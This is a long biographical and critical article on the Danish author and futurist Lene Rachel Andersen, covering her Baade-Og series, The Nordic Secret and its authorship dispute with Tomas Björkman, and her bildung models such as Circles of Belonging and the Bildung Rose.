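# Lene Rachel Andersen: Danish author, futurist and founder of Nordic Bildung

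## Education, television writing and independent publishing, up to 2017

Lene Rachel Andersen (born 15 May 1968) is a Danish author, publisher and futurist who grew up in Taastrup, a suburb west of Copenhagen. Outside Denmark she is known mostly for her English books on bildung and as president of Nordic Bildung, the Copenhagen think tank she co-founded in 2018. By then she had been publishing in Danish for more than a decade, nearly always through her own press, and that work contains the first versions of some of her later arguments in English.

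*Bildung* is a German word for education that includes a person's moral, emotional and cultural development. The Danish word is *dannelse*. Folk-bildung is bildung for the whole population through popular adult education. Folk high schools are Nordic schools for young adults, meant to form citizens; the first opened in Denmark in 1844. The notes to Andersen's podcast on Apple Podcasts describe bildung more briefly as "character development". The show's introduction, Nordic Metamodern's *About the Show*, credits bildung with the success of the Nordic countries in the modern era. Andersen argued this at length in *The Nordic Secret* (2017).

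### Economics, theology and television

Most profiles of Andersen call her an economist on the basis of her business education, but none mentions any research in economics. According to the Club of Rome's *Andersen, Lene Rachel*, she studied business economics for three years. Her Swedish publisher, Fri Tanke, lists a BA in the subject in *Lene Rachel Andersen*, and the notes to a podcast interview, Break Down. Wake Up.'s *Discovering Her Inner Compass Through Loss with Lene Rachel Andersen*, also say she finished a business degree. The media scholar Kim Toft Hansen, in *Bøgerne om alt* ("The Books About Everything"), calls her a *civiløkonom*, a Danish title for people with a degree in business economics. These accounts are consistent, since a Danish bachelor's degree usually takes three years, but they are probably not independent. The Club of Rome's text follows the first-person version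 in Global Compassion Coalition's *Lene Rachel Andersen* almost phrase for phrase. None of these accounts names the school where she studied.

After her business degree, Andersen worked for about two years as a substitute teacher and temporary secretary, then studied theology to become a pastor in the Danish Evangelical Lutheran Church. The profiles again omit the university. One account says she quit in 1993 after four years, but that cannot be right if the rest of the account is, because four years of theology, two of temporary work and three of economics before then would put her in business school at about sixteen. Fri Tanke dates her theology studies to 1993–97, which avoids this problem. Andersen grew up Lutheran and later converted to Judaism, as Portraits in Faith's *Lene Rachel Andersen* recounts, and her first book series covers Judaism, Christianity and Islam in turn.

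She had been making radio programmes and writing satire for radio and television since she was sixteen. Fri Tanke dates her comedy and entertainment work for Danish media to 1993–2001, and mentions several trips to the United States from which she "returned as a European". According to Göteborg Film Festival's *Lene Rachel Andersen*, she devoted herself to books from 2000. The difference hardly matters, since her first book came out in 2005. The profiles name no programme that she worked on, so it is harder to say how much she did in television.

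### *Baade-Og*

Andersen pitched a crime series to DR, the Danish public broadcaster, which turned it down because it was set in the future, according to Hansen. She used the idea in *Baade-Og* (Both-And), her five-volume work of 2005–2009. In it, Cornelius Magnussen, a retired television producer who is now a patient on a psychiatric ward, has produced such a series and drawn from it a theory of how patterns in the past determine what comes next. Tenna E. Rasmussen, a lifestyle journalist, arrives to interview him about how people's belongings reflect their values and stays for five days, Monday to Friday. Each volume covers one day, and the work runs to about 2,300 pages.

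Andersen wrote these books under the pen name Jesper Knallhatt, which plays on a Danish expression for being cracked in the head. Hansen writes that Andersen never hid behind the name and that people had called her Jesper Knallhatt for years. Within the fiction, nobody knows who Knallhatt was. In 2035 a professor, Pamfilia Severinsen, comes across his old computer from 2001 and finds the conversations stored on it.

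Andersen borrows the device of the found manuscript from Søren Kierkegaard's *Either-Or* (1843), in which the pseudonymous editor, Victor Eremita, finds the manuscript in an old writing desk. In her version it is found on a computer. She also borrows Kierkegaard's *diapsalmata*, the short aphorisms that break up the text. One of hers is that Danish web addresses end in "dk", which an English speaker hears as "decay". Her other model is Plato, whose Socrates questions people until they find out that they know less than they thought. Andersen reverses the roles, so that the questioner, Tenna, is the one being taught. Tenna asks the naive questions on the reader's behalf, and Cornelius makes her recite the theory back from her notes. Hansen thinks that Tenna has become a proper opponent by the later volumes.

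Andersen first tried out the method in a newspaper. In late 2005 and early 2006, *Politiken*, one of Denmark's main dailies, published her opinion pieces under the name Alexandra Absalon-Nikolajsen. She wrote them as if from the year 2035, about the Danish language, a Danish winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature and Christiania, the self-governing district of Copenhagen. Hansen treats these as a test run and dates the first volume of *Baade-Og* to 2006. Book listings give June 2005, which would put the volume before the articles. Hansen may be citing a later printing.

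No established Danish publisher would take the project, perhaps because it fitted no genre, Hansen suggests, so Andersen became a publisher herself. Det Andersenske Forlag, whose motto is about making it fun to grow wiser, specialises in popular philosophy and subjects that bear on democracy. It published nearly all her Danish books, and she also put the first volume of *Baade-Og* online for free. Publishing her own work gave her freedom over length and form, but it also meant that most of her Danish books were not selected by an outside publisher.

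#### The five pendulums

Cornelius's theory starts from the claim that culture swings as physical systems do, and that it has five pendulums moving at different speeds. The trend pendulum is the smallest and turns about every ten years, changing surface fashions. The idea pendulum shifts ideals roughly once a generation. The science pendulum governs how people relate to God and nature. The argument pendulum governs what people accept as a reason, which has moved over the centuries from religious grounds towards rational ones and may now be moving back. The fifth is the religion pendulum. Normally one or two pendulums are in motion. The religion, science and argument pendulums swung together during the Reformation, and Cornelius holds that all five are swinging at once today.

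Andersen's scheme of history owes a good deal to Hegel, who read history as reaction and counter-reaction. Kierkegaard had objected that if Hegel could really read the course of history, he should have been able to predict the future, and he could not. Andersen repeats the objection and then tries to predict the future herself. Unlike Hegel and Marx, she does not think history leads to a final society, and she sees no progress in it, only change and growing complexity. Cornelius says Marx's greatest mistake was to prescribe one solution for every culture.

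Andersen argues that complexity grows because competition forces each individual to specialise in something nobody else can do. This growth is exponential, so it cannot last. Free competition also undermines itself by ending in monopoly. Unless people change how they use resources and one another, she argues, the whole system will collapse. Hansen finds it interesting that she wrote this so shortly before the financial crisis of 2008. His reading is generous, since the passages he cites discuss competition and resources in general and don't mention banks or credit.

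The series draws on thermodynamics, chaos theory, complexity theory, evolution, the study of scale-free networks (in which a few nodes have most of the connections) and the theory of memes, ideas that spread and mutate somewhat as genes do. How well these sciences support its argument is open to question. The scheme is difficult to disprove because it counts both a ten-year fashion and the Reformation as pendulum swings. Its boldest forecast is also difficult to disprove, because Andersen insists that people can still choose which way the pendulums go.

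#### Global existentialism

Andersen calls the outlook she wants humanity to adopt "global existentialism". She reaches it by comparing the evolution of a species to one person's growth from conception to adulthood. Humanity, she argues, has been an infant and a child and is now a teenager, busy finding out who it is and slamming the door when others will not go along. In her reading of Kierkegaard's stages of life, the teenager is the aesthetic person, who lives for his own experience, and the adult is the ethical person, who can see himself through other people's eyes. She argues that humanity has to become an adult before it wrecks the planet.

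Andersen does not explicitly use Kierkegaard's third stage, the religious. Hansen calls this a possible shortcoming, and the omission is odd because Andersen suspects that argument is swinging back towards religion.

Hansen describes the teenager's failings through what she calls the contempt centrifuge. Arrogance drives science away from the common good, stupidity does the same to religion, and cynicism to business. Each also has a force that pulls inward. Business can bring prosperity, and religion can bring community and duties. For science, the inward force is *(ud)dannelse*, a pun on *uddannelse* (education) and *dannelse* (bildung). Bildung, the idea that later made her name outside Denmark, therefore already appears in her first series, though only as one part of a larger scheme.

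Andersen thinks a global community of this kind would rest on the rule of law, humanism, pluralism and democracy. Courts and laws have to function first. Humanism means granting everyone else the freedom, security and rights that one wants for oneself, and pluralism means granting them equal respect despite their differences. Democracy depends on all three. She also thinks that freedom and security seem to trade off against each other, but that a grown-up society would increase both.

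The title is her reply to *Either-Or*. Andersen keeps both either-or and both-and, because a philosophy of both-and that abolished either-or would itself be an either-or. Her example is a heap of sand from which grains are removed. No exact number of grains marks the point where it stops being a heap, because heap and not-heap are ends of one scale, and both-and is the right way to think about such cases. Other pairs remain real opposites. She can therefore hold that her core values are universal while leaving their application to be settled case by case. The third volume, *Onsdag* (Wednesday), turns the position into a declaration and introduces *Homo liquens*, the fluid human being who does not have to be one thing or the other.

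The declaration rests on the question of what kind of species humans want to be, which Andersen means fairly literally. According to Portraits in Faith, she believes that widening gaps in nutrition, education and health care will eventually split humanity into two species.

### Reviews, prizes and a government commission

*Politiken* reviewed the work in December 2006, under a headline that translates as "It is hard to think small". *Information*, a smaller daily with an intellectual readership, headlined its June 2008 piece "Kierkegaard would have been proud". The online magazine *Kulturkapellet* gave the fullest response, reviewing all five volumes. Hansen, who was also one of the magazine's editors, wrote every review, so these and his academic article are one man's opinion. He admired the books and called Andersen's body of work one of the most interesting new ones in Danish literature.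 He described his article as largely paraphrase, meant to give a picture that Andersen could vouch for herself, and left critical examination to others. He also noted that no academic had yet written about the series.

In 2007, before the series was finished, Andersen received the Ebbe Kløvedal Reich Democracy Baton, which is named after a Danish author and goes to people who take political debate beyond its usual terms. In 2012 she received the Danish librarians' Døssing Prize for her work in promoting democracy, debate and diversity. Both prizes reward contributions to public life rather than the soundness of the theory of the pendulums.

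In 2011, between the two prizes, she joined the Værdikommission (Values Commission). According to Værdikommissionen's *Værdier på spil* ("Values at Stake"), Venstre, the Conservatives, the Danish People's Party and the Christian Democrats had agreed on the commission in their budget deal for that year. They wanted a debate about positive values in Danish society, with the family and the upbringing of children among its four themes. Pernille Frahm, an opposition member of parliament, asked whether the commission was supposed to reflect the population's views or to consist of opinion-makers. The culture minister, Per Stig Møller (2011), replied in *KUU alm. del, endeligt svar på spørgsmål 79* that its report should reflect the population's values and that the commission was not to champion particular ones. Andersen, however, had just written five volumes championing four particular values.

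Møller (2011), in *KUU alm. del, endeligt svar på spørgsmål 80*, explained his choice of members only by saying that he had looked for people who could make a striking contribution to mapping and debating Danish values. Her seat is therefore evidence of her standing as a debater. It was a paid post on a small body. Møller (2011), in *KUU alm. del, endeligt svar på spørgsmål 83*, put the budget at six million kroner for 2011 and 2012, the only years the deal covered.

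### Handbooks and futures, 2010 to 2017

After *Baade-Og*, Andersen wrote shorter and more practical books. *Democracy Handbook* (2010) was published as a book and a free website, and DR's talk station P1 ran an item on it that March. She had already published *Frihed og demokrati* (Freedom and Democracy) in 2007, and *Det åbne samfund og dets venner* (The Open Society and Its Friends) followed in 2011, its title reversing that of Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Knallhatt returned once as an author, in 2013, with *Fire uetiske mænd i sengen* (Four Unethical Men in Bed).

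Andersen wrote *Danmark 2030* (2013) and *Globalt gearskift* (Global Gearshift, 2014) as a futurist. *Globalt gearskift* discusses the complexity that Cornelius had lectured Tenna about and how people can prepare for more of it. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Lene Rachel Andersen*, lists her as a futurist at Next Scandinavia, a venture with the slogan "Meaningful growth", and as a research associate at the University of Southern Denmark. It also links her to the Initiative for Science, Society and Policy. The profile gives no dates and does not describe any research she did there.

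In September 2017 she applied the gearshift idea to cities and welfare in *Fremtidens velfærd, fremtidens by* (Welfare of the Future, City of the Future). The same year she published *Testosteroned Child. Sad.* in English, again through her own press. Fri Tanke in Sweden published *The Nordic Secret*, also in English, that November.

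## The Nordic Secret: its argument and the dispute over who wrote it, 2015 to 2024

In *The Nordic Secret*, Andersen and Björkman (2017) set out to explain how Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose peacefully from the bottom of the European economy around 1860 to the top by the 1930s. The secret of the title is the folk high school. Tomas Björkman, listed second on the title page, is a Swedish entrepreneur and former investment banker who founded Ekskäret, a foundation for personal development. Andersen now says that she wrote the book and he edited it.

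According to its preface, *The Nordic Secret* began as a short debate book and grew into "solid academic research". Andersen and Björkman sent a draft to about 100 researchers, policymakers and people in the arts, and held round tables in Berlin, Leiden and Stockholm. They left out footnotes to make the book more readable and put their full sources on a website, so particular claims are harder to check from the printed page.

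They also had a political purpose. They believed that other countries could copy what the Nordics had done, and that the shift to a digital global economy made this urgent, because people who find no meaning in such a change will go to war. And they were frustrated that the Nordic countries were, in their view, selling off the institutions that had made them successful, usually on the advice of consultants.

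### From Schiller to a farmhouse on Funen

The argument of *The Nordic Secret* starts in Germany in the 1790s. Its key thinker is the poet and philosopher Friedrich Schiller, who wanted to know why the French Revolution, which had promised freedom, ended in slaughter. In letters published in 1795, he answered that the French lacked bildung. Andersen later condensed the book's argument, first in *Bildung: Keep Growing* (2020) and then in an essay, "The Danish Secret", which 麦客 translated into Chinese as *丹麦的秘诀*.

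Schiller distinguished three kinds of person. Emotional people are not free because their feelings control them. Rational people have brought their feelings into line with the norms around them, but they are not free either, because they cannot see past those norms. Moral people feel their own emotions, know right from wrong and can go against what others expect. In his view, beauty helps people develop. Calming beauty reconciles feelings with norms, and invigorating beauty shakes people out of conformity. Schiller thought only moral people could be trusted with political freedom.

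Andersen points out that he first wrote these letters to Danish friends in and around the royal school commission, and that Copenhagen's elite read them aloud to each other. N. F. S. Grundtvig, a Lutheran pastor and hymn writer, came across the new German philosophy at lectures in Copenhagen in 1802. He came to believe that every people has its own spirit, which lives in its language, songs and folklore. In England around 1830 he saw teaching by conversation at Cambridge and imagined a Danish college that taught the same way. By 1838 he wanted it to serve peasants, whom he saw as the real bearers of the Danish spirit. Andersen considers this his stroke of genius, because it turned bildung into folk-bildung.

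The first school opened in 1844 at Rødding in Schleswig, a duchy on the disputed border with the German states. The course took two years, and only the richest farmers could afford to send their sons. Andersen credits Christen Kold, a stubborn schoolteacher, with making the idea work. In November 1851 he moved into a plain farmhouse on the island of Funen with 15 young farmhands. His course lasted five months. He read the farmhands novels about Denmark's heroic past, let them ask questions, and then taught them whatever they wanted to know, from politics to new farming methods. There were no exams. From 1861 he also taught young women in the summer.

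Even so, Danes opened only about one school a year after 1853. In 1864 Denmark lost a war to Prussia, and with it Schleswig and Holstein, about a third of its land. By Andersen's count, five schools opened in 1865, four in 1866, 17 in 1867 and 11 in 1868. By 1900 Danes had opened 135 schools, of which 110 survived, and within a generation 10 to 20 per cent of rural youth were attending. She dates the first school in Norway to 1863, in Sweden to 1868 and in Finland to 1874.

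The last step of the argument links the schools to prosperity. In Andersen's account, the students went home with new skills and the confidence to speak up, and organised their neighbours. Farmers founded the first cooperative dairy in 1882, and by 1894 there were 907. By pooling their milk and pigs, small farmers could sell butter and bacon of reliable quality abroad. She writes that by 1900 Denmark had a higher GDP per head than Germany or France. Workers had a parallel movement of cooperative grocery shops, some with reading rooms upstairs.

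The next wave, which she calls folk-bildung 2.0, came from the cultural radicals, including the critic Georg Brandes and the architect and satirist Poul Henningsen. They disliked the schools' religion and nationalism but also wanted people to think for themselves, and in the 1930s they were prominent opponents of both Nazism and communism.

### The psychology

The book uses developmental psychology to explain why a few months at school could matter so much. It relies on Robert Kegan, an American psychologist who describes how adults' ways of making sense of the world grow more complex. Andersen matches Schiller's emotional person to a child between six and the teens. She matches the rational person to what she calls a self-governing adult, who takes a moral compass from the group, and the moral person to a self-authoring adult, who has their own. Tarja Lang (2018), in *Katoaako kansansivistys?*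 ("Is Folk-Bildung Disappearing?"), a review in a Finnish adult education journal, also highlights Lawrence Kohlberg's work on moral development and Christian Welzel's circles of solidarity, the idea that people feel responsible for wider and wider groups as they mature.

*The Nordic Secret* argues that Danes learned to care about two million strangers through the nationalism of 1848, when Denmark went to war over Schleswig and was about to get its first free constitution. It argues that the folk high schools then taught a sizeable minority to judge things for themselves.

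The likeness between Schiller and Kegan is interesting, but it is not evidence about Danish farmhands. Nobody could give them a developmental interview in the 1860s, so Andersen has to infer their inner growth from what they did afterwards, which is what the growth is supposed to explain. Her most vivid example, Mathilde Fibiger, is also an odd one. Fibiger was an officer's daughter and private tutor who wrote a sharp novel about provincial life at 19, and Andersen takes the novel as proof that she was self-authoring. It came out in 1851, the year Kold opened his first school, so if Fibiger had reached that stage, she had done it without a folk high school.

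### Did the schools make the Nordic countries rich?

Historians broadly agree with Andersen about the schools' purpose. According to *The development of folk high schools*, the prospectus for the first school offered peasants guidance on their situation as citizens more than on their livelihood. Rasmussen, in *The Folk High School*, likewise describes the schools as mostly residential, non-vocational and without final exams.

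The evidence for a slow start is a little less clear. According to *The Folk High School in Rødding*, more than 25 schools for young adults opened between 1842 and 1864, but all except Rødding used names such as "higher peasant school". The term "folk high school" took over only after the defeat in 1864. Part of the break that year may therefore be a change of name, although Andersen's figures for new schools also show a real jump.

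Showing that the schools caused Nordic success is much harder, because Denmark already had several other advantages, most of which Andersen herself mentions in her essay. Danes who could not read Luther's catechism could not be confirmed, and without confirmation they could not marry or find work, so by her account nearly everyone could read in the 1700s. A law of 1814 promised every child seven years of free schooling, though the state did not fully carry it out until about 1840. Britain, by comparison, had no mass public schooling until 1870.

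Land reform also came before the schools. In *The Rise and Growth of the Danish Folk High School*, Skovmand begins the story in 1788, when reforms started to break up the old village order without bloodshed. Religion is another possible explanation. *Lutheran Revival and National Education in Denmark* gives the peasant revival movements a significant part in reshaping Nordic societies. Grundtvig's followers were themselves a religious movement, so the effect of their schools is hard to separate from that of their faith.

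Andersen's best comparison is with Prussia, where Bismarck largely shut down the workers' educational associations in 1871. But Germany industrialised and grew rich anyway, so the comparison supports her claim about democracy more than her claim about wealth.

Economic historians have studied the cooperative dairies, the main link between the schools and Danish prosperity. Jørgensen (2019), in *Danish economy boosted by German migrants*, reports that Markus Lampe and Paul Sharp trace the dairies to German-speaking estate owners in the late eighteenth century. Boberg-Fazlic, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *‘Getting to Denmark’*, tested this statistically and found that the locations of early estate dairies help explain where cooperative creameries spread in the 1880s. Cheap British coal also mattered because it powered the cream separators. If this is right, the farmers of 1882 were building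 on nearly a century of dairying knowledge, and the schools may only have helped them organise.

*Tracks to Modernity* (Görges, Rove and colleagues, 2025) compared changes over the nineteenth century in Danish parishes that got a railway with changes in those that did not. Parishes with a railway grew faster and moved out of farming more quickly. They were also more likely to get a folk high school or an assembly house (a village hall associated with Grundtvig's movement). Schools and growth would therefore have tended to appear in the same places even if the schools had contributed nothing to growth.

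The same study gives Andersen some support. Across 1,855 parishes in 1915, those with an assembly house, or village hall, were about 14 percentage points more likely to have a cooperative creamery, and the gap hardly shrank when the researchers controlled for railways. Görges and colleagues think Grundtvig's institutions helped the cooperatives, but this part of their evidence is a correlation and concerns village halls rather than schools.

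The book tests its argument in a chapter of "control cases", which Telugu Rajyam's *The Nordic Secret of Beauty and Freedom* lists as Finland, Switzerland, Nazi Germany, the American civil rights movement, Nordic emigrants to the United States, and cooperatives in 19 countries. These cases differ from Denmark in too many ways to isolate the effect of folk high schools. Andersen dates Finland's first folk high school to 1874, but she and Björkman date the country's rise to the 30 years after 1918, so for more than four decades the schools were not enough. Russia ruled Finland for most of that time, which may explain the delay, but then independence is also part of the explanation.

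Reviewers have mostly not addressed the causal claim. Lang welcomed the book for bringing folk-bildung up to date, but found that it tried to cover too much, treated several areas of education superficially and left Finland out of the main Nordic story. Pető (2025), in *Book review*, mostly summarised the book and recommended it warmly to educators and policymakers. Pető also listed illiteracy among the problems the Nordic countries faced in the nineteenth century, which is hard to reconcile with Andersen's figures.

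The schools probably helped Danish farmers run their own affairs, and the timing fits, since the first cooperative dairy opened about 15 years after the boom in schools. But that is a much smaller role than being the secret of Nordic success. The book's weakest claim is that any country could repeat the experience within a generation or two, because this assumes the schools would work without land reform, literacy and railways.

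### Two names on the title page

The first edition, published on 16 November 2017, has both Andersen's and Björkman's names on the title page, and both signed the preface, which uses "we" throughout. Fri Tanke, a publishing house that Björkman co-founded, listed both as authors, as did the Danish trade listing, which gives Andersen as the publisher. The Club of Rome profile calls the book "co-written" with Björkman, and Andersen used much the same words in the essay that 麦客 translated.

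In the preface, Björkman thanked Andersen for "putting in the bulk of the hard work". In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 89*, with Andersen as his guest, the host told listeners that Björkman had said she wrote most of the book and he was more of a consultant. Even Perspectiva, the London research institute Björkman co-founded, calls her the "primary author" in *The Inner Compass, with Tomas Björkman & Rebel Wisdom* (2021).

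Nordic Bildung, Andersen's think tank, published the second edition of *The Nordic Secret* (Andersen, 2024) on 30 January 2024, with Andersen as sole author. On 20 December that year, in *Statement about The Nordic Secret and the Inner Development Goals* (Andersen, 2024), she said that she had written the book between 2015 and 2017. She called Björkman "the editor of the first edition" and accused him of travelling the world promoting her book as his own, with her as his co-author.

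Björkman replied on his website a week later. By his account, they began working together in 2015, when he knew little about bildung and she knew little about adult developmental psychology. After conversations that sometimes lasted twelve hours, they decided to write a book connecting the two subjects. He says he paid her for a year so that she could write. She did most of the historical research and drafted every chapter, and they revised the drafts together during week-long stays in London and Stockholm. He arranged publication and did most of the marketing. They agreed that both would be authors, that her name would come first and that she would keep all the income. He says that the trouble started when he began to get more of the publicity, and that in 2023 she asked his permission to publish a new edition under her name alone, which he gave.

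In both accounts, Andersen did the writing. The dispute is over whether Björkman's ideas, money and revisions made him an author. The 2017 credits support his claim, since Andersen's own edition named him as one. "Editor" may fairly describe some of what he did, but it was not the credit he received at the time. Björkman is the only source for the funding, the split of the income and the request in 2023.

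Her charge that he passed the book off as his own is harder to judge, because it partly concerns how he came across on stage and in interviews. His written biographies do name her. The Great Simplification's *Ep 48*, for instance, lists the book among his three but adds that he wrote it "together with" Andersen. Someone who believes she is the only author would still object to that wording, because it credits him as a co-author.

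### The Inner Development Goals

In her statement, Andersen also attacked the Inner Development Goals, an initiative that Björkman co-founded. Its name echoes the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Björkman describes it as a framework of the "capabilities, qualities, and skills" that people need to achieve the UN goals, and says it has more than 650 hubs worldwide. He writes that it aims to stress the importance of inner growth for humanity and the planet and to give people a place to learn from one another, without favouring any method or school of psychology.

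Andersen calls the goals either complete nonsense or a harmful misuse of developmental psychology. She thinks it unethical to appropriate the UN's goals in this way. Björkman does not address this in his reply.

She also says that the initiative misrepresents her book and Nordic history, and that nobody asked her permission to use her work. For her, inner development is only one part of bildung. Björkman answers that the goals build on neither bildung nor developmental psychology, and that the Nordic story is only an interesting case study for them. However, he has presented that story as one about inner development. He promoted the book in a TEDx talk in Berlin, *How to use personal, inner development to build strong democracies*. In The Wellbeing Project's *The Nordic Secret*, he writes that the Nordic countries put German ideas about inner development and social change into practice on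 a large scale. This account is narrower than Andersen's, but it has some basis in the book, which relies heavily on Kegan.

Andersen's remaining objection is that teachers can decide what they teach but not what people learn, because each person takes something different from the same lesson. She argues that if it were possible to set goals for other people's inner development, there would be no criminals. The Soviet Union tried to produce a predefined Soviet Man, and she calls the result an oppressive disaster. She does not object to coaching people towards goals they have chosen themselves.

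Björkman's point that the initiative prescribes no methods does not really answer Andersen, who objects to setting the outcome, whatever the method. But a published list of desirable qualities is very different from Soviet Man, and her own heroes were not neutral about outcomes either. Kold wanted his students to leave loving Denmark and believing in God, though he did not examine them on it.

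## Founding Nordic Bildung and joining the Club of Rome, 2018 to 2021

In 2018, the year after *The Nordic Secret* came out, Andersen co-founded Nordic Bildung and a sister organisation, the folk-bildung association Fremvirke. Most of her later projects have run through Nordic Bildung. Cohere+'s directory entry *Nordic Bildung* gives its size as one to three people and its activities as education, events and publishing. The entry doesn't list her co-founders or any funder. Nordic Bildung also began publishing her English books, so she was still self-publishing.

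### From European to Global Bildung Day

The first European Bildung Day took place in Berlin on Europe Day, 9 May 2019. Nordic Bildung organised it with Stefan Bergheim of the Fortschrittszentrum in Frankfurt. According to the programme in *2019 05 09 European Bildung Day 2019 in Berlin* (2019), five speakers spent the morning on what people mean by "bildung". Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and former German culture minister, spoke first. Björkman spoke about ego development, followed by Andersen on Bismarck and Danish bildung. In the afternoon the organisers asked participants what they would contribute in 2020 and who would commit to what. They were also recruiting for a European Bildung Network, which Andersen and others founded in 2020.

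The name began to change from "European" to "Global" in May 2021. *European Bildung Day 2021*, a notice from the European Association for the Education of Adults (EAEA), described that year's event, the third, as an online conference with local events. The conference page lists a Sunday morning workshop on a "European Bildung Manifesto", but by the end of the day participants had finalised a "Global Bildung Manifesto". The page does not explain the change, but two speakers were American, and a European label may have begun to seem too narrow.

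CRADALL's *Global Bildung Day 2023*, a notice from an adult education research centre in Glasgow, also dates the initiative for a global day to 2021. The Global Bildung Network still used the older name in May 2025, when it called its conference in Hamar, Norway, "European Bildung Days", according to CRADALL's *How to Promote Bildung*. None of these notices gives an attendance figure, so it is hard to say how far the events reached beyond people already interested.

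### A report to the Club of Rome

Andersen became a member of the Club of Rome in January 2019. The Club is an international group of scientists, economists, business leaders and former politicians that Aurelio Peccei and Alexander King founded in 1968 to study long-term global problems. It is best known for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model to argue that growth in population and industry would eventually reach the planet's limits.

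In June 2020 the Club of Rome (2020) announced *Bildung: Keep Growing* as a new report to the Club. The book condenses *The Nordic Secret*, then sets out a vocabulary for bildung today. In the announcement, Andersen argued that technology and globalisation are undermining nation-states and their democracy, while most people still make sense of the world in a language tied to one country. According to the Club's catalogue, the book (Andersen, 2020) presents folk-bildung as a way to restore societies and rebuild economies after the Covid-19 pandemic.

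The book is a report *to* the Club, with Andersen as its only author, and the label does not commit the other members to her argument. The Club's two presidents called the book "thoughtful and thought-provoking", but Andersen had already been a member for more than a year, and their praise does not show that anyone had tested the book's models.

### Circles of Belonging

The first of the two main models, Circles of Belonging, is a diagram of ten rings that represent whom people identify with and take responsibility for. Andersen (2021) explains the rings in *What is Bildung?*, starting with the self at the center. The next four are the family one is born into, peer groups, the family one starts as an adult, and local communities such as workplaces and sports clubs. The sixth is the nation, or religion in a traditional society. The last four are the culture zone (for her European readers,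 Europe), humanity, all life on the planet now, and life in the future. She based the model on Welzel's six circles of solidarity.

For Andersen, the big step is from the fifth ring to the sixth. People in a workplace or a club see one another from time to time, but no Dane will meet more than a fraction of the other Danes. A shared story holds a nation together, and Western countries have spent two centuries teaching theirs through schools, holidays and, later, public broadcasting. A welfare state depends on this, because taxpayers have to care about the health and education of strangers. She thinks people now need to feel something similar for the outer four rings, and that adult education should help them do so.

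She takes the distinction from the historian Benedict Anderson, who called nations "imagined communities", and says that he contrasted these with "real" ones. Anderson was more careful, and suspected that even villages where everyone meets face to face might be imagined. Her point about stories does not need the contrast. She also says that the model describes only the West over the past 200 years, and that in traditional societies the extended family takes up much of the space that peer groups and local communities have in the West.

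### The Bildung Rose

Circles of Belonging is about whom people care for, while the Bildung Rose is about what they need to understand. Andersen (2022) describes the Rose most fully in *The Bildung Rose*. She divides society into seven domains, drawn as six petals around Power, and groups them into three layers.

| Domain | What it covers | Layer | When it ignores the other domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
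| Production | Food, goods, housing, services | What is possible now | Exploitation |
| Technology | New tools | What is possible now | Disruption |
| Aesthetics | The arts, which put experience into symbols | What might be possible | Confusion |
| Power | Parliament, courts, police | What might be possible | Violence |
| Science | Factual knowledge | What might be possible | Arrogance |
| Narrative | Religion, ideology and history, with the morals they contain | What ought to be | Narrow-mindedness |
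| Ethics | Principles for unfamiliar situations | What ought to be | Anxiety |

Andersen distinguishes morals from ethics. Morals are the norms that guide people in familiar situations, and people pass them on through stories. When something new appears, such as social media, the old stories no longer give enough guidance, and people have to go back to the ethical principles behind them.

She considers all seven domains equally important and thinks a society thrives only when they are in balance, and that keeping them so is partly the job of politicians. In her view, today's rich democracies have handed too much to Production and Technology and have mostly stopped discussing what ought to be. She calls the model the Bildung Rose rather than the Society Rose because she thinks a person's inner world has to match the outer one. She thinks everyone should be able to follow a newspaper article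 about any of the domains, or at least ask a sensible question about it over dinner, though nobody has to be an expert in everything.

Andersen published an early version in the third volume of *Baade-Og* in 2007. The last column of the table resembles the contempt centrifuge in that series, where she had already identified arrogance as what goes wrong with science. Most of the column also appears in her November 2019 slides, *Rose Garden Economy*.

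#### An illustration: a town loses its factory

A hypothetical example, not taken from Andersen, is a town whose main employer, a furniture factory, is about to close because its owner is moving production to another European country. A worker there will probably think first of her own wages, then of her children and the colleagues she has known for twenty years. The football club will lose its sponsor. Taxpayers elsewhere in the country, who are in the sixth ring, will pay for her unemployment benefit. The seventh ring includes the people abroad who will get the jobs, who are Europeans like her. The outer rings include buyers in other parts of the world, the forests that supply the timber, and whoever lives in the town in fifty years.

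The Rose gives the town council a different list. Production covers the lost jobs and the suppliers who depended on the factory, and Technology covers whether newer machines could have saved it. Under Science, the council might learn whether the soil under the site is polluted and whether retraining schemes usually work. Aesthetics includes the design tradition that made the furniture sell, and Power includes the council's own planning rules. Under Narrative, people have to decide who they are if they no longer live in a furniture town, and under Ethics, what a company owes people who have worked for it all their lives. A council in this position usually spends its meetings on the top layer, looking for another employer. Andersen would want it to ask what else the town could live from and what kind of place it ought to be.

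Both models work well here as checklists because they include matters that people would miss in a hurried meeting. But neither gives the council a way to weigh the jobs lost in the town against the jobs gained abroad, which may be the hardest question it faces.

#### How well the Rose holds up

Andersen calls the Rose a sketch. She says it has proved very useful in practice, but that nobody has yet tested it systematically or compared it with other models. She is not sure where some activities belong. A carpenter on a film set could be working in Production, Aesthetics or Narrative, and medicine could go in at least three domains. When people ask where education, nature and the body are, she answers that they are (or should be) in all seven. This makes the model flexible, but it also makes it hard to find evidence against it.

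She is sometimes careless with the history she uses to support it. To show what happens when Narrative fails to keep up with Technology, she writes that the printing press led to the Reformation and that Europe then faced the Hundred Years' War. That war ended in 1453, more than sixty years before the Reformation began. The Thirty Years' War, which she also mentions, fits her point much better.

### *What is Bildung?*

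Andersen wrote the 2021 paper as the opening document of an EU-funded Erasmus+ project on bildung in adult education. DVV International, part of the German association for adult education, led the project. The European Association for the Education of Adults (EAEA) was a partner and hosts the paper. Christin Cieslak, the project manager, presented it to EAEA's readers in September 2021 in *The power of Bildung*, which lists the partners, from Ireland to Estonia (Cieslak 2021).

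The paper's main distinction is between transferable and non-transferable knowledge. Transferable knowledge is anything one person can teach another, from mathematics to fixing a bicycle, and it broadens a person's horizon. Non-transferable knowledge comes from experiences such as falling in love, losing a game or looking after a sick parent. Andersen's example is, roughly, that people can describe their heartbreak to someone else but can't pass on what it taught them. She thinks such knowledge deepens people emotionally and morally, and that the arts can pass on some of it indirectly. Bildung needs both kinds of knowledge, along with a wider sense of responsibility and the confidence to act as a citizen.

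Because teachers cannot transfer emotional growth, Andersen advises them to provide "pushback", meaning encounters with people, art or ideas that do not fit what a student already thinks. The challenge is to make it hard enough to matter without keeping people from coming back the next week.

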